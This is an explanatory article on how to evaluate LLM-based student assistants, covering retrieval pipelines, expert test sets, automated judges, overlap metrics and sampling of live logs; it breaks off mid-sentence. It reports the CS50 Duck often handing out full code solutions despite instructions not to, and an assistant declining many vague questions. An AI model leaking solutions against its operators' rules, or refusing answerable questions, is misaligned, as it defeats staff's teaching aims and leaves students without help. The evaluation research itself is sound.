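# Evaluating LLM-based assistants in real use by students: expert test sets, live queries and feedback

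## What a student assistant does and what counts as a good answer

A student assistant is a program that answers students' questions with a large language model, the kind of model behind ChatGPT. Some assistants serve a single course and explain its lectures and exercises. Others serve a whole faculty and answer questions about timetables, scholarships and forms. Usually the assistant first looks up passages in course or university documents and gives them to the model along with the question, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The staff who run such a system need to know how good its answers are. This is hard to establish, partly because "good" covers several qualities, and an answer can have some of them without the others.

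A few assistants have very large numbers of users. *Improving AI in CS50* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the CS50 Duck, the chatbot of Harvard's introductory computer science course, had reached about 211,000 students and 10 million queries by mid-November 2024, largely through the open online version of the course. At CS50's workshop for educators in July 2025, Malan, Liu and Zhao (2025), in *Teaching CS50 with AI*, put the totals at 317,000 users and 15 million prompts. Most assistants have far fewer users. *An AI Teaching Assistant for Motion Picture Engineering* (2026) compares its own 43 users with those of the Duck and of four other tutors, which had between 16 and 400. Students also do not always use the assistant their university offers. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that only 15 percent of the students in the University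 of Maryland's trial of its own study assistant used it.

### From the student's message to the log entry

*A Large-Scale Real-World Evaluation of an LLM-Based Virtual Teaching Assistant* (Kweon, Nam and colleagues, 2025) describes one assistant in enough detail to follow how it handles a question. The team, from the South Korean university KAIST, ran the assistant for 14 weeks in autumn 2024 in an introductory AI programming course with 477 students. It used OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini.

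Preparation starts before any student asks a question. Over the semester, the developers collected 59 lecture materials (slides, code notebooks and transcripts of recorded classes) and split them into 1,502 chunks of up to 2,048 tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. Neighboring chunks share 256 tokens so that an explanation split between them keeps some of its context. A second model then turns each chunk into an embedding, a long list of numbers computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.

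Suppose a student asks "When is Project 1 due?" and follows up with "What is the task about?" A search on the second message alone would probably miss the relevant material, because only the first message mentions Project 1. The system therefore uses gpt-4o-mini to condense the conversation into a search query, in this case "Project 1 task contents". It computes an embedding for that query, compares it with the stored embeddings and takes the five nearest chunks. A common measure of nearness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings treated as arrows in space. It is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Fetching more chunks can improve the answers, but it also raises the cost and the waiting time. The developers settled on five after some trials.

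Next the system assembles the prompt, the full text the model receives. It contains standing instructions, the conversation so far, the new question and the five chunks. The instructions include the logistics of the class and the current date and time, which the model needs to interpret phrases like "last week's practice". In a smaller example from Malan and colleagues, the question is "What is flask?" The search finds a few lines of lecture captions introducing Flask, a Python library for web applications, and the program pastes them under the question.

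The model writes its answer from all this, and the KAIST system then logs the student's ID, the conversation, the question, the answer, the time and the retrieved passages.

### Where it goes wrong

Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues (2024), in *Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System*, drew up a list of failures from three systems, one of them a tutor that Deakin University in Australia built for a pilot in a unit of 200 students:

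1. The documents do not contain the answer.
2. A document contains it, but the search ranks that document too low.
3. The search finds the passage, but a later step that trims the material drops it.
4. The passage reaches the model, which fails to pick out the answer.
5. The answer comes in the wrong format, say a paragraph where the student asked for a table.
6. The answer is too general or too specific.
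7. The answer leaves out part of what the passages contain.

Points 1 to 3 concern the documents and the search, so a better model that writes the answer does not fix them, even though models have improved a great deal since the list came out in January 2024.

Students often ask questions that no single page answers. Before releasing MiNIonek, an assistant for a faculty of the Warsaw University of Technology, Kucia and Gawlik (2026, *Beyond Benchmark Scores*) asked students which questions they had recently needed answered and collected 322. For 49 percent of these, annotators could not name a single page that held the answer, because the question depended on the student's personal situation or on live data, or was too ambiguous to match to a page. Some of these questions may still be answerable, since a vague question may have a good answer once the student explains it.

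The search can also miss the right material when a student refers to a quiz question by its number, because the number has almost nothing in common with the question's text. In tests of the tutor described in *Multi-sourced AI Tutor for Non-Native English Speaker Students* (2026), an ordinary search across all course materials found the right quiz or exam question in 50 to 83 percent of cases, depending on the category, and the developers concluded that they needed a separate component for such references. Making the quizzes searchable also pushed lectures out of the top results. When students asked about concepts, similar quiz and exam questions took up 7.5 of the top ten results on average.

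The model can still misread the right passage when it is in the prompt. Barnett and colleagues typically saw this when the passages contained too much noise or contradicted each other. Leaving last year's syllabus in the collection with this year's could be enough to cause the error.

The system can also misunderstand the question. If the condensed search query in the KAIST example had named Project 2, every later step would have worked properly on the wrong question. Sometimes students are unsure what they are asking, and a teacher in the room would ask them to clarify. *AI Meets Mathematics Education* (Barghorn, Sotnikova and colleagues, 2026) quotes a calculus student who proposed an argument about a series and then wondered in the same message whether the task was to calculate, simplify or find an expression.

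Sometimes an assistant should not answer at all. The prompt in *Reducing Barriers to Academic Support* (2026) instructs the model to use only the retrieved teaching materials and to avoid speculation when the evidence is thin. The tutor in *On-Premises Multi-Course RAG Tutoring for Business Education* (2026) may broaden its explanation with material from the rest of the course when it finds no qualifying passage in the selected module. This seems sensible for a concept that comes up again later in the course, but much less so for an exam date. The system in *A didactical-driven teacher assistant for a dimensional modeling course* (2026) errs towards abstaining. It gives no answer when it cannot classify a question, and many of the questions it declined were too vague. The paper suggests that asking the student a follow-up question would be better, and leaves open whether such an assistant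 would outperform one that always tries to answer.

Most of these failures look the same to the student, who sees a fluent answer with a wrong deadline in it. The fix may be to add a document, change the search or rewrite the prompt, and staff can tell which is needed only if the log includes the retrieved passages.

### What makes an answer good

In September 2023 a student in an introductory Python course got stuck on an exercise in Dodona, an online platform for learning to code. The exercise was to compute the distance between two points on Earth, given their coordinates in degrees. Python's sine and cosine functions take angles in radians. The student knew that a conversion was necessary and had written `math.radians(x1)` and three similar lines. But these lines didn't store the converted values, so the formula still used degrees, and in one test the program printed 9981 km instead of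 8948. The student suspected a mistake in the formula, but the formula was correct. Three minutes later a teacher replied that the statements had no effect and that the student needed to store the results, and showed how: `x1 = math.radians(x1)`.

*Evaluating LLMs for Answering Student Questions in Introductory Programming Courses* (Van Mullem, Mesuere and Dawyndt, 2026) uses this question in a test set. An expert wrote a reference answer to compare with the assistant's answer. The reference answer makes the same point as the teacher's reply.

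Suppose that an assistant had instead sent back the entire program, with all four lines repaired and the distance rounded to a whole number, as the exercise requires. Every line would be correct, but the student could paste it in and pass the tests without learning what had been wrong. Van Mullem and colleagues consider an answer pedagogically unsound if it gives a complete solution instead of a hint, uses concepts that the students have not yet grasped, or uses terminology that differs from their teachers'. Their reference answers do not reveal full algorithms or complete code.

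Giving the solution away is a matter of degree. The teacher's reply and the reference answer both contain a line of code, and in this exercise that line is nearly the whole missing idea. A stricter teacher might have asked only what happens to the value that `math.radians(x1)` computes. Raters, the people who score answers under written instructions, therefore need to know how much of the solution their course allows an answer to reveal.

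We can use the same question to distinguish the other qualities. The last column of the table gives invented answers, each with one main fault.

| Dimension | What a rater asks | A poor answer to the `math.radians` question |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Is what the answer states true? | "Your distance formula is wrong." |
| Completeness | Does it contain what the student needs? | "Those four lines have no effect," and nothing on what to do about it |
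| Relevance | Does it keep to the question? | The repair, followed by a page on the history of navigation |
| Fit to what the student wanted | Is it the kind of help the student asked for? | A sound general explanation of radians that ignores the student's code |
| Suitability for teaching | Does it leave the student the work that is the point of the exercise, in terms the course uses? | The whole corrected program |
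| Proper refusal | Does the assistant decline or ask back when it should, and only then? | "I can only answer questions about the lectures." |

Barghorn and colleagues, who built an assistant for a calculus course at EPFL in Lausanne, turned several of these into scales. Correctness and completeness have three points each. An answer is fully correct only if it has no conceptual errors, and one with a small arithmetic slip that does not impair understanding is mostly correct. Relevance has four points: clear and focused, verbose but relevant, partially focused, and unfocused or misleading. For fit, the instructors first decided what the student wanted (an explanation, a hint, a verification, a correction, a full solution or a clarification) and then marked the answer as fully aligned, partially aligned or misaligned with that. For example, a full derivation would help one student, who asked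 where the 1/2 in a published solution had come from, but would spoil the exercise for another, who was stuck on a series and asked for a hint.

Fit and suitability can also conflict. If a student asks for the full solution to a graded problem, an assistant that supplies it fits the request perfectly but does what the course staff wanted to prevent. Averaging scores across the dimensions would hide this conflict.

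To estimate how often an assistant gives too much away, Liu and colleagues looked for blocks of code in about 10 million messages from the CS50 Duck, which is instructed not to give direct solutions to homework. They found code blocks in 22 percent of responses. The rate was 20 percent under GPT-4 and 25 percent under its successor, GPT-4o, so changing the model altered the assistant's behavior without the staff intending it. The measure is crude, since two lines of syntax count as much as a finished program. Still, when the team read the messages, they found that code the Duck presented as a "basic example" was often a full answer.

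When judging completeness, a rater may treat a remark as surplus even though the student needs it. One generated answer to the `math.radians` question explained the error correctly and added that the student should round the final distance. An expert and an automated judge (a language model that scores another model's answers) each gave it 4 points out of 5, citing the remark on rounding as surplus. But the exercise does require a rounded number, and the student's program cuts off the decimals. If the student fixed only the radians, the program would still fail every test in which the decimal part is a half or more. The remark is therefore surplus when the answer is compared with the reference answer, but not when it is compared with what the exercise requires. Either standard is defensible, but a score means little unless we know which one the rater applied.

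Measuring refusal takes two numbers, the share of questions calling for a refusal that the assistant answered anyway and the share of answerable questions that it refused. Both are needed because an assistant can get a perfect score on the first by refusing every question, or on the second by refusing none. As Kucia and Gawlik point out, questions generated from the documents are answerable by construction, so a test made only of those can't show whether the assistant refuses when it should.

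### Three kinds of evidence

Staff can learn about these qualities in three ways. They can try the assistant on a test set, which is a fixed list of questions chosen beforehand, usually with reference answers. They can have teachers or teaching assistants rate its answers to live queries, the questions that students ask the deployed assistant for their own purposes. They can also use buttons, surveys or interviews to find out what students thought of the answers they received.

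Comparison with a reference answer, a teacher's review of the log and student feedback measure different things, so they can give very different results for the same answer even when nobody has made a mistake. The invented answer with the complete program contains the one necessary teaching point, so its score against the reference answer would depend on how heavily the scoring penalizes extra material. A teacher reading it in the log would probably mark it down for doing the exercise for the student. The student, whose tests all suddenly pass at twenty to midnight, has every reason to press the thumbs-up button.

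Developers disagree about which evidence staff should collect and when. Barnett and colleagues concluded from their three systems that validation of a RAG system "is only feasible during operation", because nobody knows in advance what users will ask. Van Mullem and colleagues object to giving students assistants whose answers haven't been rigorously checked, since a wrong answer from an official tool reduces students' trust and may send them to general chatbots that have no teaching rules.

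## The case for testing on expert-written answers before release

Students ask about things they do not yet understand, so wrong answers are hard for them to notice. Van Mullem and colleagues therefore want someone who knows the right answer to see the errors before students do. They also want fair comparisons. If staff rewrite the prompt in week six and the answers look better in week seven, the new prompt may be an improvement, or the exercises in week seven may be easier. Testing both prompts on the same questions and judging the answers by the same standard rules out easier exercises as the explanation.

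Experts also have to write a test set's reference answers only once, and staff can then test every later prompt and model against them. Van Mullem and colleagues would like developers to do this testing before release, rather than give a class the tool first and evaluate it afterwards, as is usual.

The UK Department for Education (2026), in *Generative AI*, its guidance for English schools and colleges, also expects suppliers to test new versions and models before release, and to test with "a diverse and realistic range of potential users". It does not ask for reference answers.

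### Building the Dodona test set

In one semester of 2023–2024, students in the Python course sent their teachers 1,140 questions through Dodona, in English or Dutch. Van Mullem and colleagues drew 200 of them at random from across the semester, which avoids the bias of picking questions that teachers happen to remember. They kept 170 after removing questions that lacked context, had nothing to do with the course material, asked about grades or contained personal information that could not be sent to a model provider.

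The removals made the set cleaner, but they also took out the vague and off-topic questions, so the set reveals little about refusal.

Each entry includes the student's question, the student's code, the description of the exercise, the failed tests and the student's preferred language. Nobody could have answered the `math.radians` question without the code.

One of the course's teaching assistants then wrote a reference answer to every question. Each reference answer consists of a short diagnosis of the problem and a reply to the student. When a question was about the student's own program, the teaching assistant tested the suggested fix to make sure it worked.

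To score a new answer, an automated judge compares it with the reference answer and counts how many of the same teaching points it covers. The judge does not see the student's question. Its instructions define six scores:

| Score | The answer, compared with the reference answer |
|---|---|
| 5 | Covers everything or suggests an equivalent solution |
| 4 | Covers all core ideas, with a detail added or missing |
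| 3 | Has the main ideas, with a few extra details or one core idea missing |
| 2 | Is too wordy, raises unrelated issues or misses two or more key points |
| 1 | Misses most key points, misleads or contains incorrect information |
| 0 | Has none of the key points |

A score of 3 is the pass mark, meaning the answer is fit to show to a student. The team had adjusted the judge until its scores were close to an expert's on 100 sample answers.

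A mean score of, say, 3.3 is hard to interpret without a baseline. For 134 of the 170 questions, the archive held the answer a teacher had given during the course, under the usual time pressure. The team used these answers as the baseline, and the judge scored them against the same references.

### How the models did against the teachers

The teachers averaged 2.925 out of 5. Gemma 27B, an open model that a university can run on its own machines, averaged 1.82. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 3.32, and the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash averaged 3.335. In the final comparison of recent models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, only GPT-5 mini scored below the teachers. Newer models have since replaced most of these, but staff can test the replacements on the same 170 questions.

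The test also measures cost alongside quality. The average cost of an answer ranged from 0.3 to 4.2 US cents. Gemini 3 Flash cost about half a cent per answer, so answering all 1,140 questions of the semester would have cost $5.67. Switching off the reasoning step of Claude Opus 4.5 nearly halved its cost and lowered its score by 6 percent.

For deciding whether to release an assistant, the share of answers that pass is more useful than the mean score. In a run with minimal reasoning, 82 percent of Gemini 3 Flash's answers reached the pass mark of 3, compared with 65 percent of the teachers' answers. The model's other 30 answers, out of 170, fell below it. At that rate, a semester of 1,140 questions would produce about 200 failing answers. In Dodona, Van Mullem and colleagues have a model draft each answer and a teacher edit it before the student sees it.

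The models matched the reference answers better than the teachers did, but the comparison was not quite even. The teachers' average covers 134 questions, while the models' averages cover all 170. Students had solved the 36 extra questions themselves or no longer cared about them, and these questions may have been easier. The team had also tried many prompts on these same questions, with the same judge, and kept the one that scored best. The teachers had no similar chance to refine their answers. They were also writing to students who could write back. In the `math.radians` case, the student thanked the teacher four minutes after the reply, regardless of how it would score for completeness.

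Recent models seem to cover an expert's teaching points at least as well as busy teachers do, but comparing texts can't show whether students learn more from the models' answers.

One expert wrote all the reference answers. Van Mullem and colleagues acknowledge that a single expert may not cover every valid solution or teaching style, and they recommend that several experts write answers independently and then agree on a common version. A colleague might also have told the `math.radians` student about the rounding, in which case every model that mentioned it would have gained a point instead of losing one. Nobody knows how often this would happen across the 170 questions, because no second expert answered any of them. Asking a colleague to answer thirty of them without seeing the first expert's answers would give a rough estimate.

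An expert's preferences bias comparisons between two prompts less, since both prompts are judged against the same preferences, but some bias remains. If the expert likes short answers, the prompt that asks for short answers has an advantage.

Small differences in scores mean little with a test set of 170 questions. A pass rate of 82 percent, for example, has a confidence interval (the range of true values reasonably compatible with the sample) of roughly 76 to 88 percent. Scores of 3.32 and 3.335 are too close to show which model is better.

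### Why counting shared words fails

ROUGE and BLEU, devised for summaries and translations respectively, are older and simpler ways to compare an answer with a reference. They count the words and phrases that two texts share, cost almost nothing to run, and give the same result every time. Van Mullem and colleagues advise developers to try such measures first, but found them unsuitable for answers to students.

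A short example shows the problem. The reference answer to the `math.radians` question contains the words "you need to assign the value to a variable". Let us treat those nine words as the whole reference. The simplest form of ROUGE doubles the number of shared words and divides by the total number of words in both texts. BLEU looks at single words and at runs of two, three and four words. For each length it computes the share of the answer's runs that also occur in the reference, and then it multiplies the four shares and takes the fourth root. (It also penalizes answers shorter than the reference, which doesn't matter here.)

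| Answer | Right? | ROUGE | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You do not need to assign the value to a variable." | No | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| "You need to reassign the results to the same variables." | Yes | 0.53 | 0 |
| "Python throws your conversion away because nothing stores it." | Yes | 0 | 0 |

The first answer states the opposite of the truth but gets by far the best scores, because it repeats all nine words of the reference and adds only "do" and "not". The second comes from the teacher's real reply. It has five words in common with the reference but no four-word sequence, so one of the four shares that BLEU multiplies is zero, and so is the product. The third scores zero, though it is arguably the best hint because it leaves the student to work out the repair.

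Adhikari (2026), in *AlgoRAG*, found the same problem on a larger scale. The study's assistant uses DeepSeek V3 to explain theoretical computer science, and its answers to 179 questions were compared with reference answers written by instructors. Every answer had a BLEU score of zero. Adhikari attributes this to the measure, because two valid proofs may share almost no phrases. That explanation is plausible, but wrong answers could also have scored zero, and the study did not rate correctness directly. Its own quality score mostly measures form, such as whether an answer has clear steps and a worked example.

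Human ratings and word-overlap scores agree only loosely when both are applied to the same answers. In *Evaluating LLM-Based Institutional Information Chatbot Responses Using a Preliminary Human-Scored Analytic Rubric*, Lumbantoruan, Sinaga and colleagues (2026) had students rate ChatGPT's answers to questions about their university in Indonesia. Over 44 answers, the correlation between ratings and word overlap was 0.39 for one version of ROUGE and 0.26 for BLEU, where 1 is a perfect relationship and 0 is none. For ratings of accuracy alone, the correlation with the same version of ROUGE was 0.12, though on only ten answers.

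Overlap scores can also fail to rank models. *EuroExec* (2026) compared six models on 32 business questions with expert-written answers. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 all had a ROUGE score of 0.41, but human raters gave them 3.78, 3.57 and 3.30.

The measures do better when the right answer is a name. The questions in *CUS-QA* (2025) are about Czech, Slovak and Ukrainian people and places. BLEU and ROUGE ranked text-answering models on them much as human annotators did, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.83, but the ROUGE correlation fell to 0.48 for single answers. A simple text match could be a reasonable first test for a faculty assistant that has to name an exam room, but not for a programming tutor.

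### What recruited testers add

A test set supplies the questions, so it does not show how real students word their own, read the answers and decide what to do next. Before release, staff can examine these steps by asking recruited testers to try the assistant, often on set tasks.

*Generative AI-Based Virtual Assistant using Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes such a trial, held over two days in June 2024. Bachelor's students worked through eight scenarios about examinations and regulations, each with a multiple-choice question. In one scenario, a student misses an exam because the bus left early. One group could use the assistant for the first four scenarios and the other group for the last four, so the developers got answers to every scenario both with and without it. An "I don't know" option discouraged guessing. If a student misunderstands a correct reply, this design records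 a failure, whereas comparing the reply with a reference answer would record a success.

Recruited testers can also hold a conversation, which exposes faults that don't show in a single answer. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *EduWild*, recruited 200 college students online to try ten chatbots that educators had set up, and paid for no new reference answers. Half of the students, chosen at random, used the original chatbots. The other half used versions with added instructions against six common faults, such as asking several questions at once or skipping a step that the educator had prescribed. Conversations averaged 1.41 of these faults with the original chatbots and 0.49 with the modified ones. Because the students were assigned at random, the added instructions probably caused the difference. But the team knew which faults to target only because they had first studied 900 conversations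 with the chatbots' real users.

Testing by the builders is a weaker substitute. In *Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that educators from the same training course mostly tested the routine uses they had in mind. Their tests missed 74 percent of the adversarial use (attempts to misuse the chatbot) that later came from users.

### When the prompt or the model changes

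An assistant may switch to a different model after it has passed its tests. When the CS50 Duck moved to GPT-4o, the share of responses containing code blocks rose from 20 to 25 percent, and the share of conversations containing them rose from 44 to 56 percent. Liu and colleagues at CS50 found this in the logs, which by then held 3.2 million messages from the GPT-4o period. Because the two models served students at different times, the logs alone can't rule out that students had begun to ask for more code.

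Asking both models the same questions before the switch would have removed that doubt, provided there were enough questions. On 170 questions, a rise from 20 to 25 percent means eight or nine more answers with code, which chance could easily produce. Staff would need several hundred questions, perhaps a thousand. This is less work than it sounds, because a program can count code blocks and the questions therefore need no reference answers. At Gemini 3 Flash's price in the Dodona test, a thousand answers cost about five dollars.

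Changes to the prompt usually call for human judgment. In summer 2024 the CS50 team picked 50 questions that students had sent the Duck over the past year: 15 requests for code, 15 debugging problems, 10 error messages and 10 questions about concepts. They generated two answers to each, one with the current prompt and one with a new prompt that told the model to ask leading questions instead of diagnosing the error. Then 29 people who had taught on the course compared the pairs, without a "correct" answer to refer to, and made 1,309 judgments.

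The staff preferred the new prompt on requests for code, by 54 to 41 percent, and the old one on debugging, by 53 to 46. They were often split over the same pair of answers, and their comments suggest this was because the old prompt gave away too much and the new one often helped too little. Before any student had seen the new prompt, the exercise showed the team that it was not ready. It also showed a weakness of one-answer tests, when one rater refused to prefer the new prompt's opening question without knowing what help would follow.

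In autumn 2024, 72 current teaching fellows at Harvard and Yale played the student in whole conversations with two versions of the Duck at a time and picked the better conversation. They made 480 comparisons in all. There were three versions: one with the original prompt, one with a revised prompt that included four example exchanges, and one that the team had trained further on 50 example conversations. All three ran on GPT-4o mini, so differences between underlying models did not affect the result. The staff preferred the new versions to the original about 60 percent of the time, but 480 comparisons were too few to show which of the two new versions was better.

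The comparison did not include the summer's new prompt in its plain form, although both later versions built on it, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from the examples. Using realistic conversations also makes the versions harder to compare, because only the first message comes from the fixed list. After that, each tester writes something different to each version.

The Dodona team could try prompts much faster because the judge did the scoring. They left out one piece of information at a time and scored the answers again. Leaving out the line number to which the student had attached the question made no difference. Telling the model what to do worked better than telling it what to avoid. But when so many prompts are tried on the same 170 questions, part of the winning prompt's lead is luck, because some prompt was bound to suit those questions. Staff can guard against this by setting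 aside a third of the questions and using them only once, for the final choice.

### Repeating and rewording the questions

A model can answer the same question differently each time, so a score based on one answer per question depends partly on luck. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such a score can miss. The test consists of 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that aren't steaming. The tasks come in groups of four, an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but not the difficulty. Each of 18 models attempted every task six times.

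The five best models were right 96 to 98 percent of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then applied a stricter standard, which required a model to get all 16 answers right across four tries at each of the four tasks in a group. By that standard the five models averaged 86 percent. Differences between models also grew, with GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5.5 rising from 6.6 points to 29.4.

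For example, a model that always solves three tasks in a group and solves the fourth on five of six tries is right on 23 of 24 tries, or 96 percent. There are 15 ways to pick four of the six tries at the fourth task, and only 5 of them avoid the error, so the group's score on the strict measure is one third.

Much of the fall from 97 to 86 percent is thus arithmetic, since succeeding 16 times in a row is harder than succeeding once. The pattern of the errors is more informative. Averaged over the models, about half of the shortfall came from tasks that a model got wrong on all six tries, and half from tasks that it got right on some tries and wrong on others. Repeating a question exposes unstable answers, but stable errors often depended on the wording, which repetition cannot show. Among the 12 best models, 61 to 85 percent of the groups with any failure had only one failing version, while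 the model solved the other three every time.

These error rates do not apply to a course assistant. The team kept only tasks that at least one model had failed, and more than half of the tasks included a picture. Misread pictures caused 73 percent of the wrong answers. On text alone, the nine best models scored between 83 and 97 percent on the strict measure. But these models did not have to search for documents. In an assistant that does, rewording a question can also change the answer by changing the search query and the passages it retrieves.

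Rewording a question takes an expert almost no effort as long as the right answer stays the same. The `math.radians` student could have asked "Is my formula wrong?" or "Why am I a thousand kilometers off?", and the same reference answer would work if the same code were attached. Four wordings of each of the 170 Dodona questions, with four runs each, make 2,720 answers. They would cost about $13.50 at Gemini 3 Flash's price, plus the cost of the judge. Staff could then report the share of questions on which all 16 answers scored 3 or more, alongside the average score. That share is more useful than the average for a question such as the date of an exam, which hundreds of students will ask in their own words.

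## The case for rating answers given to real students

A test set counts each question once, while the log of a running assistant counts it as often as students ask it. Suppose a faculty assistant gets nine of ten test questions right and fails only on the exam date. Its test score is 90 percent. But if four in ten live queries concern the exam date and it answers all the others correctly, only 60 percent of the answers students receive are right.

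People who favor rating live answers think the 60 percent is the figure that matters because it describes the help students got. To calculate it, we multiply each kind of question's share of all queries by the fraction of that kind the assistant answers correctly, then add up the products. Before release, experts can estimate how often the assistant will be correct on each kind of question, but they can only guess how often students will ask it, and a bad guess makes the total inaccurate even if the experts judge every answer perfectly.

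The log also includes questions that a cleaned test set leaves out. The Dodona team dropped questions that lacked context, but students still send them. A rater who works from the log also sees the answer that the student received, produced with the prompt, model and documents in use that day. If the collection contained an outdated syllabus for two weeks in October, the log would include any wrong deadlines the assistant gave because of it, which a test in September could not have found.

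### Six hundred conversations in Colorado

Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants*, rated live answers from a GPT-4 assistant in three computer science courses at the Colorado School of Mines. In spring 2024, 589 users opened 12,060 conversations with it and asked more than 20,000 questions. The team drew 200 conversations at random from each course: an introductory course with Python, one on computer organization and one on operating systems. They labeled the answers by hand as correct and helpful, unhelpful (which included answers that missed the point) or erroneous.

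They judged 554 of the 600 answers (92.33 percent) correct and helpful, 33 (5.5 percent) unhelpful and 13 (2.17 percent) erroneous. Nearly half of the errors were slips in computation, and the rest were conceptual errors. In one case the model misread the formula for the average time a computer needs to fetch something from memory, so it gave the student a wrong result.

Even an error rate of 2 percent amounts to more than 400 wrong answers over 20,000 questions. Because the sample contains only thirteen errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1.3 to 3.7 percent, or roughly 250 to 750 wrong answers in the semester.

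The 92 percent figure also warrants caution because the authors, who are current or former employees of the for-profit company HiTA AI, were rating a system they had built themselves. They don't report how often raters agreed. The figure is also an unweighted average over three courses, each of which supplied 200 conversations regardless of how busy it was. If one course produced half of the traffic, its answers should count for half of the total.

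### Which answers to count

Before drawing a sample, staff have to define the population, the full set of answers that the result will describe, by deciding which weeks, courses and users to include.

In the Colorado log, 21 percent of the conversations contained no question because someone had opened the page and left. Developers testing the system produced 4 percent of the conversations, some of which were also empty. Both groups should be excluded from an estimate of how well the assistant answers students. Repeated questions should be kept, so that each question counts as often as students ask it. If the staff changed the model or the prompt in week seven, they should treat the conversations before and after the change as two populations, because an average over both would not show how well either version performed.

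The choice of weeks can matter a great deal. In *Your Students Don't Use LLMs Like You Wish They Did*, Kobler, Clemson and colleagues (2026) studied conversations from five chatbots, four of which were optional study tools instructed to guide students rather than give them answers. For each of these four, a single week accounted for at least 41 percent of the semester's use. The highest share was 59.7 percent, in an exam week, for DrNucleicAlice, a molecular biology tutor at the University of Sydney. Students' messages were also 36 to 96 percent shorter in assessment periods than in quieter weeks, and shorter messages give the assistant less information to work with.

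Suppose 60 percent of the queries arrive in exam week and the assistant gets 8 percent of them wrong, against 3 percent in the other thirteen weeks. The true error rate is 6 percent, but a sample from the ordinary weeks gives 3 percent. Sampling the same number of answers from every week raises the estimate only to 3.4 percent, because exam week makes up just a fourteenth of the sample. Sampling a fixed fraction of all queries, say every fiftieth, weights each week by its share of the queries.

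The fifth chatbot in the study, StudyChat, had no significant spikes in use. It served an artificial intelligence course in which students could use it on all their assignments. Staff can check their own log for a peak before they decide anything, because counting queries per week doesn't require rating any answers.

### One answer or a whole conversation

Evaluators can sample single exchanges (one student message and its answer) or whole conversations. This choice changes the result even when the raters agree about every answer.

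There are several valid ways to measure how often an assistant is wrong, and they can give different results. Suppose that 90 of 100 conversations are short, with two answers each, all correct, and the other ten are long, with 20 answers each, two of them wrong. Of the 380 answers, 20 are wrong, or 5.3 percent. The average error rate per conversation is 1 percent, and 10 percent of conversations contain an error.

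*AI in the Wild* (2026), an analysis of college students' chat logs, gives every submitted log equal weight. This is reasonable for describing how students converse, because otherwise a few very long conversations would dominate the results. But to measure the share of answers that are correct, each answer should count equally. Liu and colleagues in Colorado describe their sample both as 200 conversations and as 200 questions per course, so it is unclear whether they measured correctness per conversation or per answer. The difference is probably small, since 86 percent of their conversations ended within three rounds. It would be larger for the conversations in *The StudyChat Dataset* (McNichols, Ikram and Lan, 2025), which have a median of 4 student messages but a mean of 7.6.

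A rater who scores a single exchange should still see what came before it. *Micro-level AI Feedback Features and Student Responses in Consecutive LLM Tutoring Interactions* (2026), which reanalyzes the StudyChat log, handles a student's first message differently from later ones because a message's meaning depends on its place in the conversation. The list of chatbot faults that Liu and colleagues drew up for *EduWild* includes starting to teach without finding out what the student has already tried. A rater who sees only the fourth answer can't tell whether the student explained this in the first message.

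Kobler and colleagues compared the two units directly. They took 100 conversations from each of the five chatbots, 12,650 messages in all, and had a language model judge, among other things, whether students were exploring the subject or just extracting answers. In the turn-by-turn method, the model classified each student message and gave its confidence. For example, one student asked how to convert glycerol into glucose, which the model classed as exploring with confidence 0.66, and then asked for sample exam questions, which it classed as answer-seeking with confidence 0.86. The conversation's score is exploring's share of the total confidence, 0.66 / (0.66 + 0.86), or 0.43. In the other method, the model read the whole conversation and counted its exploring and answer-seeking stretches.

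Turn-by-turn and whole-conversation scoring gave very different results. On 248 conversations that the researchers had also rated, turn-by-turn scoring with GPT-5 put 72 percent in the same category as the human rater, compared with 19 percent for whole-conversation scoring. On whether students resisted hints, agreement with the human rater was 63 percent for turn-by-turn scoring and 47 percent for whole-conversation scoring. Turn-by-turn scoring showed that answer-seeking dominated 66.5 percent of the conversations with the four study tools and 92 percent of those with StudyChat. Whole-conversation scoring missed much of this pattern.

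The human ratings in this comparison were of whole conversations, so the failure was in a model's attempt to sum up a dialogue in one go, and it doesn't show that people can't judge whole conversations. The study also measured what students did, not whether the answers were right. Still, the result is a reason for caution about asking anyone for a single score. A rater who must give one number to a conversation with nine good answers and one wrong formula has to decide how much the formula matters, and two raters may decide differently without knowing it. If they score each answer separately, the answer with the wrong formula gets its own score.

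The sample in this study suits its purpose but not ours. Kobler and colleagues sampled conversations from four length bands to include both long and short ones, but left out any with fewer than four messages. In Colorado, about 31 percent of conversations ended after one answer, and this cutoff would exclude all of them. Much of a faculty assistant's work is answering students who look up a date and leave.

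To estimate an error rate, it makes sense to sample single exchanges and show the rater the conversation up to that point. Exchanges from the same student tend to be similar, so 200 answers to a few heavy users contain less information than 200 answers to 200 students.

### Drawing the sample

The simplest method is simple random sampling. A program picks, say, 200 exchanges from the population, giving each the same chance of being chosen. The share of wrong answers in the sample is the estimate for the whole population.

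In stratified sampling, staff group the exchanges by course, week or kind of question, and draw at random from each group, or stratum. If they group by week and draw from each week in proportion to its number of exchanges, the sample can't miss exam week or include too much of it by chance.

Staff can also oversample strata where they expect problems, rating more of those answers than the size of each stratum warrants. These strata might be answers with a thumbs-down, answers for which the search found nothing similar, or answers after which the student asked the same thing again. Raters then spend less time reading correct answers. But the sample no longer resembles the log, so overall estimates have to weight each stratum's results by its share of the log.

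Take 1,000 queries, of which 800 are routine and 200 carry some such flag. The assistant gets 2 percent of the routine ones wrong and 20 percent of the flagged ones, so there are 16 + 40 = 56 wrong answers and the true error rate is 5.6 percent. Staff rate 100 answers from each group and find, on average, 2 errors among the routine answers and 20 among the flagged. Dividing 22 errors by 200 ratings gives 11 percent, nearly twice the true rate, because flagged answers make up half of the sample but only a fifth of the log. To correct this, we multiply each group's error rate by the group's share of the log:

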